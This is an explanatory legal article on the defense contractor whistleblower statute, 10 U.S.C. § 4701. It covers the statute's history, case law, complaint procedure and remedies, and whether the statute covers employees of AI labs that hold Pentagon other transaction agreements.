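# Defense contractor whistleblower protection (10 U.S.C. § 4701) and AI labs with Pentagon contracts

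## What is the defense contractor whistleblower law, and which disclosures does it protect?

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the United States Code forbids organizations working for the Defense Department or NASA from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector workers. Separate statutes cover particular industries and subjects, such as defense and NASA contracting, securities violations, and the stimulus projects of 2009.

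The law protects a report if its subject is on one list, the person who receives it is on another, and the employee reasonably believes that the information shows the problem reported. Such a report is called a "protected disclosure". An employer who fires, demotes or otherwise discriminates against an employee for making one commits a reprisal, and the employee can complain to the Defense Department's Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog. The statute uses that name, but under an executive order of September 2025 the office also uses the title Department of War Inspector General, as on the cover of its *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2026).

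### How the text grew

Congress enacted the law in October 1986 as 10 U.S.C. § 2409 and rewrote it in 1994. The 1994 wording was still in force in January 2007, according to the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees*. It protected employees only when they disclosed information about a "substantial violation of law related to a contract" to a member of Congress or to an authorized official of an agency or the Justice Department. Disclosures about waste or danger were protected only if they also concerned such a violation.

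In January 2008 Congress expanded both the list of protected disclosures and the list of people who could receive them. It removed the word "substantial" from the clause on violations of law and added disclosures about gross mismanagement of a defense contract or grant, gross waste of the department's money, and substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The new recipients, listed in *10 USC 2409*, were congressional committee staff, Inspectors General, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency) and Defense Department employees who oversee or manage contracts. The same amendment introduced the "reasonably believes" standard.

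The largest rewrite came in section 827 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013, enacted on January 2, 2013. It extended protection to subcontractors' employees, added abuse of authority to the protected subjects, expanded "violation of law" to include rules and regulations, and created a parallel list for NASA contracts. It also protected disclosures to courts, grand juries, and the employer's own staff responsible for dealing with misconduct, so workers no longer had to go outside the company to gain protection. The act barred employers from having workers waive their rights, but it exempted much intelligence work. In an alert titled *Congress Further Empowers Whistleblowers in the Defense Industry* (2013), the law firm Wiley Rein told its clients to expect fewer defenses and more duties to notify staff.

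From July 1, 2013, these changes applied to new contracts and new task orders. They applied to an older contract only if the parties modified it to add a clause to that effect, and the contracting agency only had to make "best efforts" to include the clause. The pre-2013 text therefore governs some disputes from years later.

The amendments since then are smaller, and the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* list them. Congress extended protection to employees of grantees and subgrantees in 2014 and of personal services contractors in 2016. An act of January 1, 2021 renumbered section 2409 as Section 4701, effective January 1, 2022, so older cases and reports cite the old number. In December 2022 Congress applied the longer list of employers to the rest of the section, because several provisions on investigation and remedies still mentioned only contractors. It also let the agency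 head consider disciplining Defense Department officials involved in a reprisal. The December 2024 amendment requires the agency head to notify the complainant and the Inspector General of his or her decision in writing within 30 days of receiving the Inspector General's report.

The 2013 act also created Section 4712 of Title 41, which gave employees of other federal agencies' contractors much the same rights. It began as a four-year pilot and is still in effect. According to a fact sheet from the whistleblower office of the U.S. House of Representatives, Section 4712 generally covers federal contracts and grants, but Section 4701 applies instead to those from the Defense Department or NASA. Both laws protect disclosures about essentially the same subjects, made to essentially the same recipients. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and the Energy Department is subject to both laws,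 and the contract at issue will usually determine which one a worker invokes.

### Subjects with a link to a defense contract

Section 4701 protects an "employee" of a contractor, subcontractor, grantee, subgrantee or personal services contractor. Its wording does not require the employee to work on the government contract personally, but the employer must hold a contract of the kind the statute defines.

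Most of the protected disclosures concern the government's business with that employer. They cover gross mismanagement of a Defense Department contract or grant, gross waste of department funds, abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant, and violation of a law, rule or regulation related to one, including violations during bidding. The law defines "abuse of authority" as an arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority that is inconsistent with either the department's mission or successful performance of the contract or grant. The reference to the department's mission is broad, but the abuse must still relate to a contract or grant.

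The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered how close the link must be in *Sana Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services* (2023). Kappouta was a linguist for Valiant on a Defense Department contract in Baghdad. In December 2017, an intoxicated co-worker shoved her at the embassy bar. She did not want to report it, but State Department security officers and a Valiant manager pressed her to, and the manager assured her that nobody would retaliate. She gave a written statement. Managers then decided to transfer her to Basra. She resisted and asked Army officials whether the Army had requested the move, which it had not. Valiant fired her, partly for bypassing its management.

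The DoD Office of Inspector General (2019) substantiated Kappouta's complaint, but the courts dismissed it. On appeal, nobody disputed that she had adequately alleged punishment for her report. The Ninth Circuit held, however, that reporting a violation of law is protected only if the violation relates to the purpose of the defense contract or affects the services that the contractor provides under it. The after-hours shove she had reported did neither. Kappouta pointed to clauses in the contract that required an ethics code and the detection of criminal conduct, but the judges thought that relying on such general clauses would turn every quarrel between colleagues into a federal whistleblower case. For contrast, they cited a 2018 appeal in which employees had raised a concern about the contracts themselves, objecting that their company was winning them with deliberately low labor estimates.

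The test is a reasonable reading of "related to", but it left a worker with no remedy under this law after two organizations had urged her to speak. A favorable Inspector General's report also does not bind a judge on questions of law.

A breach of the contract is a different thing from a violation of law, and the Inspector General has treated the difference as decisive. The case is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2019) into Willowheart, a small company that supplied armed guards to an Army special operations training facility at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. In late 2017 one of its guards went to two Army Inspectors General and to the contracting officer's representative, the official who monitors a contract day to day. Across these reports he alleged, among other things, that:

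- the company had hired an armed guard under the age of 21;
- it had made a disabled veteran pay up front for his own entry physical;
- it left guard posts unfilled when people were sick or away at training;
- it had changed its fitness standards without consulting the union.

The investigators accepted the first two. State rules and the contract both set the minimum age at 21, and the contract incorporated a federal clause on equal opportunity for veterans, so each report concerned a violation of law related to the contract. They considered the unfilled posts and the fitness standards only breaches of the contract and the union agreement, and such breaches are not on the list. Willowheart argued that a man with seven unprotected allegations out of nine could not have acted in good faith. The investigators rejected this argument because the failed allegations had no bearing on the ones that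 qualified.

### Reasonable belief

The employee does not have to be right, and in *Kappouta* the Ninth Circuit called the standard relatively forgiving. But the employee must sincerely believe that the facts show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, and a disinterested observer who knew the relevant facts must be able to reasonably conclude the same.

The standard tolerates error, as Willowheart shows. The contracting officer's representative had told the complainant, a guard, that North Carolina law did not apply on a federal base and that another guard had reported the underage hire months before. By the time of that conversation, the young guard had turned 21. Five days later, the complainant filed the same allegation with an Army Inspector General. The DoD Office of Inspector General still found his belief reasonable, because a federal statute, the Assimilative Crimes Act, can apply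 state criminal law on federal land. An official's assurance that no law applies therefore does not defeat a claim, at least where there is a respectable argument that the official is wrong.

### Danger to public health or safety

One category of protected disclosure reads, in full, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It is the only category that doesn't mention a contract, a grant or the agency's money, and it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. Taken literally, it covers a defense contractor's employee who reports a danger in a product that the company sells only to civilians.

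The drafting history gives that reading some support. In 2008, Congress listed all the subjects in one sentence, but the words tying the others to the Defense Department did not apply to the danger clause. In 2013, Congress moved the clause into its own subparagraph, again without writing in a link to a contract.

No court appears to have ruled on the point. The *Kappouta* judges quoted the danger clause when they listed the protected subjects, but decided the case on the clause about violations of law. The opinion would still help a contractor's lawyer, especially its remark that "Congress reminds us of the limits of the statutory scope at each step". But every phrase the judges quoted to support that remark comes from the subparagraph on contracts. The literal reading looks like the better one, but it rests on the statute's wording, and a judge reluctant to turn a procurement statute into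 a general safety law for every company with a Pentagon contract could cite *Kappouta* against it.

The same words appear in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, and the developed case law on "substantial and specific" comes from decisions under that Act. Those decisions do not bind a court applying Section 4701, but they are the obvious place to look for guidance. The *Kappouta* court took its reasonable-belief test from a decision under the same Act.

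The main authority is the litigation over Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional aide that underfunding had left her with too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department removed her. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, found that she had merely disagreed with a policy on which reasonable people could differ. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the board had wrongly applied a test meant for claims of gross mismanagement. A policy choice can also create a danger, so the board had to consider the danger separately.

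The court then set out what to weigh:

- how likely the harm is, with no protection if it could come about only under "speculative or improbable conditions";
- how soon it may occur, since a harm in the near future counts for much more than a distant one;
- how serious the consequences would be.

The likelihood and timing of the harm help determine whether a danger is specific, and its seriousness helps determine whether the danger is substantial. The judges illustrated this with two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment is not.

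When the case returned two years later, the Federal Circuit applied the factors in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Chambers had told the reporter that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that this statement was protected because it identified a place, a cause and a harm that had already happened, and because her expertise in public safety made her belief more reasonable. The court did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, although she argued that it was part of the same warning.

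A disclosure can qualify before any harm has occurred. The Federal Circuit said the successful cases rested on specific evidence of past harm or on "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". In one case, a designer of body armor reported that real anti-personnel mines greatly exceeded the threat level he had been told to design for. In another, an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right training. Her allegations were detailed enough for the board to hear the case, but that did not mean she had won. The court gave no rule for weighing one factor against another, so it is unclear how a small chance of an enormous harm would fare. The earlier decisions it relied on suggest such a claim would be difficult, because they exclude a danger "only potentially arising in the future" and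 a peril too vague to involve any particular person, place or thing.

Both *Chambers* and the Willowheart case concerned too few guards. The DoD Office of Inspector General found no substantial and specific danger in Willowheart's empty guard posts, but it did not work through the factors, so its treatment looks abrupt compared with *Chambers*. The most likely distinction is that Chambers could point to a result, more accidents, while the Fort Bragg guard described a shortage but not its consequences.

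### Who has to receive the report

A report on the right subject still fails if it goes to the wrong person. The present text has seven kinds of recipient:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an Inspector General;
- the Government Accountability Office;
- a Defense Department or NASA employee responsible for contract oversight or management;
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
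- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the company (or other employer) who has the responsibility to investigate, discover or address misconduct.

An employee also makes a protected disclosure by starting a court or administrative proceeding about waste, fraud or abuse on a defense or NASA contract or grant, or by giving evidence of misconduct in one.

The list of recipients does not include journalists, outside experts, advocacy groups or the general public. The federal employees' law is far more generous here, since Chambers won protection for a statement she made to a newspaper. A contractor's employee can cite her case to show what a specific danger looks like, but not to justify going to the press. Not everything is safe to share with a listed recipient either, because a note to the 2013 act provides that the act creates no new right to disclose classified information.

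Protection for disclosures to the employer's own staff is important because many people raise a problem at work before they take it anywhere else. The disclosure must go to someone responsible for investigating, discovering, or addressing misconduct, so complaining to a colleague without that responsibility does not count.

The entry for government contract staff has caused problems, as in the case of John Edwards, who worked for Science Applications International Corporation, a large defense contractor. In 2010 he began to suspect co-workers of overbilling the government. He told senior managers, who did nothing. Normally he would have gone next to the government's technical representative on the contract, but he suspected that this official was involved in another questionable arrangement. He instead told the official's supervisor and a second official with management duties on the contract,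 who asked for immediate corrective action. The company soon removed Edwards from all his projects, and it had dismissed him by the end of 2011.

The Inspector General rejected his complaint on the ground that neither official was an authorized recipient. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, protested in a letter (POGO (2014)) that the investigators had asked whether the second official was responsible for contract "oversight and management", when the statute's wording is "oversight *or* management". According to POGO's *DoD IG Narrowing Whistleblower Protections*, this meant Edwards could have gained protection only by reporting to the person he distrusted. POGO is an advocate for one side, but it has the stronger argument about the wording.

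Today's text might protect someone in Edwards's position for reporting to the company's managers alone, which did not protect him in 2010. But the 2010 law also listed "an authorized official of an agency", a phrase that might have covered the two officials, and Congress removed it in 2013.

### Reprisals at the government's request

Since 2013, the statute has prohibited reprisals even when a Defense Department or NASA official requests them, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" within that official's authority. A hint or complaint from a program office does not excuse a reprisal.

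Willowheart tried to use the exception, arguing that Army regulations and its contract left it no choice but to suspend a guard of doubtful reliability. Ten days after the guard's last report, the company's president had questioned him by video (for three hours, by the guard's account) about why he had gone outside the chain of command, then suspended him without pay as a security risk and possible "insider threat". Company rules forbade employees to contact the client "for any reason at any time". The older text governed the case because Willowheart's contract dated from January 2013 and never received the new clause, but the DoD Office of Inspector General still answered the argument on its facts. It found that the only reason to doubt the guard's reliability was that he had made the reports. The Army official who certified guards at the facility reviewed the company's file and found nothing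 to disqualify him.

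## What can a worker do after retaliation, and what can be won?

Under Section 4701, a worker has three years after a reprisal to complain to the Inspector General. The worker can sue the employer only if the agency then denies relief or runs out of time.

### Filing the complaint

A worker files a reprisal complaint with the Defense Department's Inspector General, or with NASA's if it concerns NASA. A member of Congress or a company manager can receive the original disclosure but not the reprisal complaint. According to the Defense Information Systems Agency's notice *Reprisal Complaints*, members of the armed services may start with their own service's Inspector General, but contractor employees must report directly to the Defense Department's.

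Under *Subpart 203.9* of the defense procurement rules, the worker must sign the complaint and include:

- the name of the contractor;
- the contract number or, if the worker doesn't know it, a description good enough to identify the contract;
- the violation of law, rule or regulation that led to the disclosure;
- the nature of the disclosure and who received it;
- the nature and date of the reprisal.

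The third item fits the statute badly, because a worker who reported a danger to public safety may have no violation to name. It looks like a leftover from the pre-2008 law. Leaving it blank should not defeat a valid claim, but it would be safer to describe the danger there and explain that the disclosure is based on it.

The Inspector General's office cannot investigate anonymous or third-party reprisal complaints, said Marguerite Garrison, then a deputy inspector general, in *‘Whistleblower Law’ Gains Momentum*, an article from the military's media service, DVIDS. The statute limits what the Inspector General may reveal about the worker, but the procurement rules require the office to notify the contractor when it investigates.

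The Inspector General can dismiss a complaint without investigating if it is frivolous, if it does not allege a prohibited reprisal, or if another federal or state proceeding that the worker started has already addressed it. The last ground can apply to a worker who first files a state lawsuit or a complaint with another agency over the same firing.

### The deadlines, with dates

The Inspector General has 180 days from receiving the complaint to dismiss it or to send a report to the worker, the employer and the head of the agency. If the investigation takes longer, the worker can agree to an extension of up to 180 days. After receiving the report, the agency head has 30 days to order a remedy or deny relief.

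The worker can sue as soon as the agency head denies relief, or once 210 days have passed since the complaint without an order. If there is an extension, the worker can sue 30 days after it ends. The only other condition is that the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith. The court hears the case *de novo*, meaning it decides the facts for itself instead of reviewing the agency's decision. Either side can ask for a jury. The worker has two years to sue from the day the right to sue arises.

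For a complaint filed on June 1, 2026, the dates are:

| Step | No extension | Full extension |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector General's report due | November 28, 2026 | May 27, 2027 |
| Worker may sue if no order has come | December 28, 2026 | June 26, 2027 |
| Last day to sue | December 28, 2028 | June 26, 2029 |

An earlier denial means an earlier deadline to sue. If the agency head denied relief on December 10, 2026, the worker could sue immediately and would have until December 10, 2028.

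The full extension therefore delays a lawsuit by six months but does not shorten the time for bringing one. Whether the worker should agree to it depends mostly on how the investigation is going, because the Inspector General's determination is admissible at trial under the U.S. Code. A favorable finding is valuable evidence for the worker, but the employer can show the jury an unfavorable one.

The statute does not pause the two-year period for suing while a late investigation continues. Whistleblower Network News reported that military and contractor reprisal investigations averaged 541 days in 2018. If an investigation of that length began on June 1, 2026, it would end in late November 2027. Without an extension, nearly eleven of the worker's 24 months to sue would have passed by then.

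On a plain reading of Section 4701, a worker whose complaint the Inspector General dismisses without investigating can sue once the 210 days are up, because no order will normally follow a dismissal. The statute does not address this situation directly. The whistleblower provision of the 2009 stimulus act did, allowing workers to sue whenever an Inspector General declined to investigate, according to *Subpart 3.9* of the general federal procurement rules.

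### Who has to prove what

Section 4701 uses the burden of proof in 5 U.S.C. § 1221(e), part of the law that protects federal employees. The burden has two stages, both of which favor the worker, and it applies before the Inspector General, the agency head and the court.

The worker must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The disclosure need not be the main reason. According to an article in the National Law Review, the worker does not have to prove a retaliatory motive either, under the 1993 Federal Circuit decision *Marano v. Department of Justice*. It is enough to show that the person who made the decision knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterward for a reasonable person to conclude that it played a part.

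In the Willowheart case, the president's questions to the guard about his reports showed that the president knew of them, and the suspension came soon enough afterward to meet the timing element.

The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. This is a much heavier burden than the worker's. Under the federal employees' law, courts weigh three things, which the National Law Review takes from *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999):

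- the strength of the employer's evidence for its decision;
- the strength of any motive to retaliate among the people who made it;
- how the employer treats similar employees who are not whistleblowers.

A company that fires a researcher for poor performance two weeks after the researcher files a safety report would need more than a plausible explanation. Bad reviews written before the report would help the company, as would records showing that it dismissed other researchers for similar work. If the criticism started only after the report, the company would struggle to meet the standard.

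### What a worker can win

If the agency head finds a reprisal, he or she can order the employer to:

- take steps to end the reprisal;
- reinstate the worker, with compensatory damages (including back pay) and the benefits and terms of employment that the worker would otherwise have had;
- pay the costs that the worker reasonably incurred in bringing the complaint, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses.

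In court, the worker can seek compensatory damages and the other relief available under § 4701. The statute does not cap compensatory damages, which cover emotional distress, according to the National Law Review.

A court can award exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer instead of compensating the victim, only in a suit to enforce the agency head's order after the employer disobeys it. The agency must file that suit, and the worker may join it or file one. An employer has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court and must obey it in the meantime unless that court suspends it.

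If the agency denies a worker's complaint, there is no order to enforce, so the worker probably can't get exemplary damages. Congress mentioned these damages only in the paragraph on disobeyed orders, so a lawyer would have difficulty arguing that the "other relief" available in an ordinary lawsuit includes them.

The law offers no reward. Anyone who wants a share of money that the government recovers has to use the False Claims Act, a separate law on fraud against the government.

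For workers who receive much of their pay in shares, the largest loss may be equity that had not vested when they were fired. Reinstatement on the terms that would have applied without the reprisal should restore the vesting schedule. If the worker doesn't go back, someone has to value the lost shares, and neither the statute nor the defense procurement rules provide a method.

Suppose a dismissed worker loses 4,000 shares that would have vested in equal parts over the next four years. The shares are worth $50 each at the dismissal and $120 at a trial two years later. The loss is $100,000 if only the 2,000 shares that would have vested by the trial count, at the old price, and $480,000 if all 4,000 count at the new price. The employer would argue that the worker might have left before the shares vested, and that equity from a new job should reduce the award. If the company is private, the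 two sides could also dispute the share price. How to value unvested equity under Section 4701 should be treated as an open question.

### Waivers, confidentiality agreements and arbitration

No "agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment" can waive the rights and remedies in Section 4701, so an employer cannot remove them in advance through an employment contract or staff handbook.

Section 883 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 bars the Defense Department from awarding a contract to a company that makes its employees sign internal confidentiality agreements restricting lawful reports to the department's own investigators or law enforcement officers about waste, fraud or abuse on a defense contract. A similar government-wide ban covers money from fiscal 2015 onward. Under the general procurement rules, each bidder must declare that it does not require such agreements,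 and the contracting officer may rely on that declaration unless there is reason to doubt it.

This rule is narrower than Section 4701. It concerns waste, fraud and abuse, so it does not clearly cover an agreement that stops employees from reporting a danger to public safety. It also does not mention reports to Congress, and nondisclosure forms for classified information remain valid. A company that violates the rule becomes ineligible for the contract, but unlike Section 4701, the rule gives the worker no claim for damages. A worker punished for breaking a confidentiality agreement would do better to rely on the waiver ban, as long as the report was a protected disclosure.

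Whether an employer can compel arbitration is a harder question. Many employers require staff to agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and Section 4701 does not mention arbitration. Workers argue that the statute provides for a trial in federal court, with a jury if either side wants one, and that a condition of employment cannot waive this. Employers reply that arbitration changes only who hears the claim, since an arbitrator can award the same damages. They can add that Congress expressly banned mandatory arbitration clauses in 2010 for employees who report securities fraud, and could have done the same here.

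In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that an employer could compel arbitration of a claim under Section 4712, whose waiver ban has the same wording. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the statute's provision for a jury trial gives workers a respectable argument against it, but an employer will probably invoke any arbitration clause the worker has signed. The clause should not affect the complaint to the Inspector General, because the government is not a party to it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would bar compulsory arbitration of the claims it covers.

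### How often complaints succeed

The Inspector General rarely finds a reprisal. The office closed nine reprisal investigations between April and September 2025 and substantiated one, according to DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The nine include complaints by service members and civilian employees, so they do not give a success rate for contractor employees alone. The substantiated complaint came from a contractor employee, a security guard who had reported neglected duties and falsified time records, among other things. Honeywell had directed a subcontractor to remove the guard.

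For the following six months, DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists 15 concluded administrative investigations, including those into misconduct by senior officials. In March 2026 the office announced another finding in favor of a contractor's employee, in DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, LLC, Crane, Indiana* (2026). A government official had directed the company to remove the employee from a contract. According to DoD OIG's (2026) summary, the complaint alleged that the employee had made protected disclosures during a Navy investigation of that official.

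Figures for contractor employees alone are older. Simmons's *The Stats Don't Lie*, a law firm commentary written when the law was still section 2409, counted 54 contractor complaints among 274 reprisal complaints in one reporting period. The inspector general's office investigated only a few and substantiated none. Federal News Network's *New tactics by DoD inspector general mean more whistleblower cases resolved* reported a total of four substantiated contractor cases in the seven years after Congress strengthened the law.

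Most complaints end before anyone has investigated whether a reprisal took place, so the absence of substantiated cases does not support Simmons's conclusion that "Strong compliance programs work." POGO's *Watchdog Finds Majority of Pentagon Whistleblowers Out of Luck* reported that the office dismissed 91 percent of civilian, contractor and subcontractor complaints without investigation in fiscal years 2013 to 2015. That figure overstates the problem for contractors' staff, because the office usually sends civilian employees to a different agency, the Office of Special Counsel. But some dismissals may rest on a mistaken reading of the law, as POGO argued in the case of John Edwards.

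Other workers settle, and a settled case does not count as substantiated. The Inspector General now encourages workers to try a neutral mediator inside the office before a formal investigation. Still others go to court after 210 days. A low substantiation rate is therefore poor evidence of how often contractors retaliate, or how often workers settle or win in court. It does give workers good reason not to count on a favorable report from the Inspector General.

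A worker also can't count on a prompt investigation. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Whistleblower Protection* (2017) found that more than 83 percent of the civilian and contractor reprisal investigations closed in fiscal 2013 to 2015 missed statutory or internal deadlines. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) found little change. In fiscal 2018, about 85 percent of the Defense Department inspector general's reprisal and senior-official investigations ran late. The average that year was 541 days, up from 394 in 2017 and about 50 percent longer than the 360 days the statute allows even with a full extension.

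GAO also examined the parallel law for other agencies, Section 4712, during its pilot years. According to the National Law Review, Inspectors General investigated 44 of 127 complaints and had substantiated none in the investigations they had completed. They judged that the law did not cover another 51. Many new contracts lacked the required clause on telling employees about their rights, so some workers may not have known they could complain. These figures cover agencies other than the Pentagon, although the defense rules require a similar clause in every contract.

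The statute gives the agency head 30 days to act on a report, but even a favorable report may not bring a quick remedy. In August 2025 the Air Force was still reviewing what to do about Honeywell. The Army had not yet acted on a fiscal 2024 report against another contractor, L.C. Industries, citing pending litigation.

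## Does the law cover employees of AI labs that work for the Pentagon?

Section 4701 covers an AI lab's employees if the lab is a contractor or subcontractor on an ordinary Defense Department contract. It is unsettled whether the best-known AI agreements also trigger this coverage, because at least two of them use a legal form that Congress created as an alternative to contracts.

### The agreements

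In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each for work on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as produce text. The total will reach $800 million only if the office exercises every option on all four awards, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*.

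Breaking Defense called the awards contracts, a word the press uses loosely. Anthropic's announcement described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". The Pentagon's June 2025 contract notice listed OpenAI's award as the same type of agreement, named the recipient as OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and estimated that the work would finish in July 2026. For Google and xAI, the office's announcement used only the word "awards", which could mean any kind of agreement.

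An other transaction agreement is a binding federal agreement, made under special authority, that is not a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress gave NASA this authority in 1958. It gave the Defense Department a version for research in 1989 and later added one for prototypes, according to the department's 2017 guide for its negotiators. These agreements are attractive because they are exempt from the standard procurement rules, which put off many technology companies.

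Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon broke down in 2026. The company wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

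Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California rejected one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. Section 4701 cannot help the company because it protects workers from employers. But the dispute affects which of Anthropic's employees the law covers, because it threatens the business that would make Anthropic a contractor or subcontractor.

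OpenAI agreed in 2026 to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems, and the department later made agreements with other firms. An employee working under one of these newer agreements, or under Google's or xAI's 2025 award, first needs to know its legal form.

### Is an other transaction agreement a "contract"?

Section 4701 defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency", and a contract as one "awarded by the head of an agency". It does not mention other transaction agreements, and no court or Inspector General appears to have decided whether they count as contracts under the section.

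The argument against coverage starts with the law that authorizes these agreements, which lets the department enter into transactions "other than contracts, grants or cooperative agreements". That law is in Title 10, as is Section 4701, and it would be odd for the same agreement to count as a contract under one section but not under another.

The whistleblower law's history supports the same conclusion. When Congress wanted to protect employees of grantees, it added grantees by name, and it did the same for personal services contractors. It has never added other transactions. The bill to expand Section 4701 that the Senate passed in May 2026 does not mention them either (Congressional Record, *Senate Floor*, 2026).

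Lawyers for a lab could also cite old Pentagon guidance. The Department of Defense's *"Other Transactions" (OT) Guide for Prototype Projects* (2001) has an appendix headed "Statutes Inapplicable to 'Other Transactions'", and item 14 is section 2409, the whistleblower law under its former number. But the text under the heading describes the statutes only as "not necessarily applicable", offers the list "for guidance only", and tells officials to check each statute for themselves.

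The list also includes the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, which binds most private employers whether or not they do government work. A statute on the list can therefore still bind a company with one of these agreements. The 2017 guide dropped the appendix but kept the instruction to examine each law, along with the rule of thumb that a requirement generally applies if it is "not tied to the type of instrument used". This rule doesn't help workers much, because Section 4701 is tied to contracts and grants.

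The best argument for coverage is that an other transaction is a contract in the ordinary sense, an enforceable exchange of promises. In *"Other Transactions" Are Government Contracts, and Why It Matters* (2019), the government contracts lawyer Nathaniel Castellano argues that other transactions are exempt from many procurement statutes but are still contracts with the United States, subject to the special rules for such contracts. He was concerned with matters such as suits against the government and officials' power to bind it, not with whistleblowers.

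The original NASA law also supports the view that other transactions are contracts. It authorized "contracts, leases, cooperative agreements, or other transactions". A lease is plainly a contract, so listing something separately from "contracts" does not prove that it isn't one. On this view, "other than contracts" means "other than procurement contracts". The 2017 guide defines a procurement contract as a contract subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, which implies that there are other kinds. Section 4701 uses the word "contract" without specifying procurement contracts.

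A worker can also point out that the 2017 guide classes prototype agreements as "acquisition instruments" because the government is acquiring something for its direct benefit. Congress has repeatedly expanded the law to cover more of the people who see defense money misspent. It is hard to see why the law would protect a researcher whose employer has a small defense grant but not one whose employer has a $200 million agreement to build AI for the military.

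The argument against coverage is somewhat stronger. A grant can also be a contract in the ordinary sense, yet Section 4701 treats grants separately, which suggests that it uses "contract" in the narrower, technical sense. Castellano himself quotes Paul Dembling, who drafted the NASA law and said decades later that an other transaction is not a procurement contract, cooperative agreement or grant, and so is exempt from the laws that apply to them. Dembling's recollection does not bind a court, but it is strong evidence and matches how the Pentagon has used the authority. A worker whose lab has only an other transaction agreement has an arguable claim, but can expect the lab to ask a judge to dismiss it before the court considers the alleged reprisal.

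The parties could reduce the doubt by writing whistleblower protection into the agreement. In ordinary contracts, *Subpart 203.9* requires a clause on informing employees of their rights, even when the department is buying commercial software. That rule doesn't apply to other transaction agreements, so they include a similar clause only if the parties negotiate one, though under the 2017 guide officials should consider the protections in the standard clauses.

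If a lab promised to follow Section 4701, the department could hold it to the promise, and a worker could cite the promise as evidence that both sides thought the law applied. The promise would be a weaker basis for a worker's own federal claim, because an agreement between the lab and the department cannot give the Inspector General or a court powers that Congress has withheld.

### Other routes to coverage

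If an Army command also buys a year's access to a lab's models through an ordinary procurement contract, the lab has been "awarded a contract with an agency", however small the purchase. Its employees can then argue much more easily that the law covers them.

The form of the larger agreement still matters because several of the protected subjects must relate to a contract or grant. Suppose a lab has both an ordinary Army contract and a prototype agreement, and an employee reports that the lab broke the law while carrying out the prototype work. If the prototype agreement isn't a contract, the report may fall outside the protected subjects even though the employer is a contractor. Reports of gross waste or of a danger to public safety avoid this problem because they don't have to relate to a contract.

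An AI lab's employees may also be covered if the lab is a subcontractor. Anthropic's 2025 announcement described Claude as integrated into "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir, a data analysis company with large defense contracts. It also mentioned versions of Claude built for national security agencies that run on Amazon's cloud infrastructure. Section 4701 covers a subcontractor's employees but doesn't define "subcontractor". A lab that adapts a model for a prime contractor's Pentagon project should qualify, but a lab that sells the prime contractor the same subscription it sells to everyone else would argue that it is only a supplier.

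If a cloud company sells a lab's model to the Pentagon, the lab may be its subcontractor, but if the lab makes the sale and rents the cloud company's computers, the cloud company may be the subcontractor instead. A lab that works under someone else's other transaction agreement faces the original difficulty again, and such a firm is a "subawardee" in the 2017 guide, not a subcontractor.

The supply chain designation makes this route uncertain for Anthropic employees because it restricts how defense contractors may use Claude on Pentagon work. If a subcontract ends as a result, an employee who makes a report afterward could no longer rely on it for protection.

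If a prototype succeeds and the department chose its maker competitively, the department can award a follow-on "production contract or transaction" without another competition, according to Castellano. An ordinary production contract would bring the lab within Section 4701, but a production agreement made as an "other transaction" would leave open whether the law applies. Two labs doing identical production work could therefore owe their employees different duties, depending on which kind of agreement each signed.

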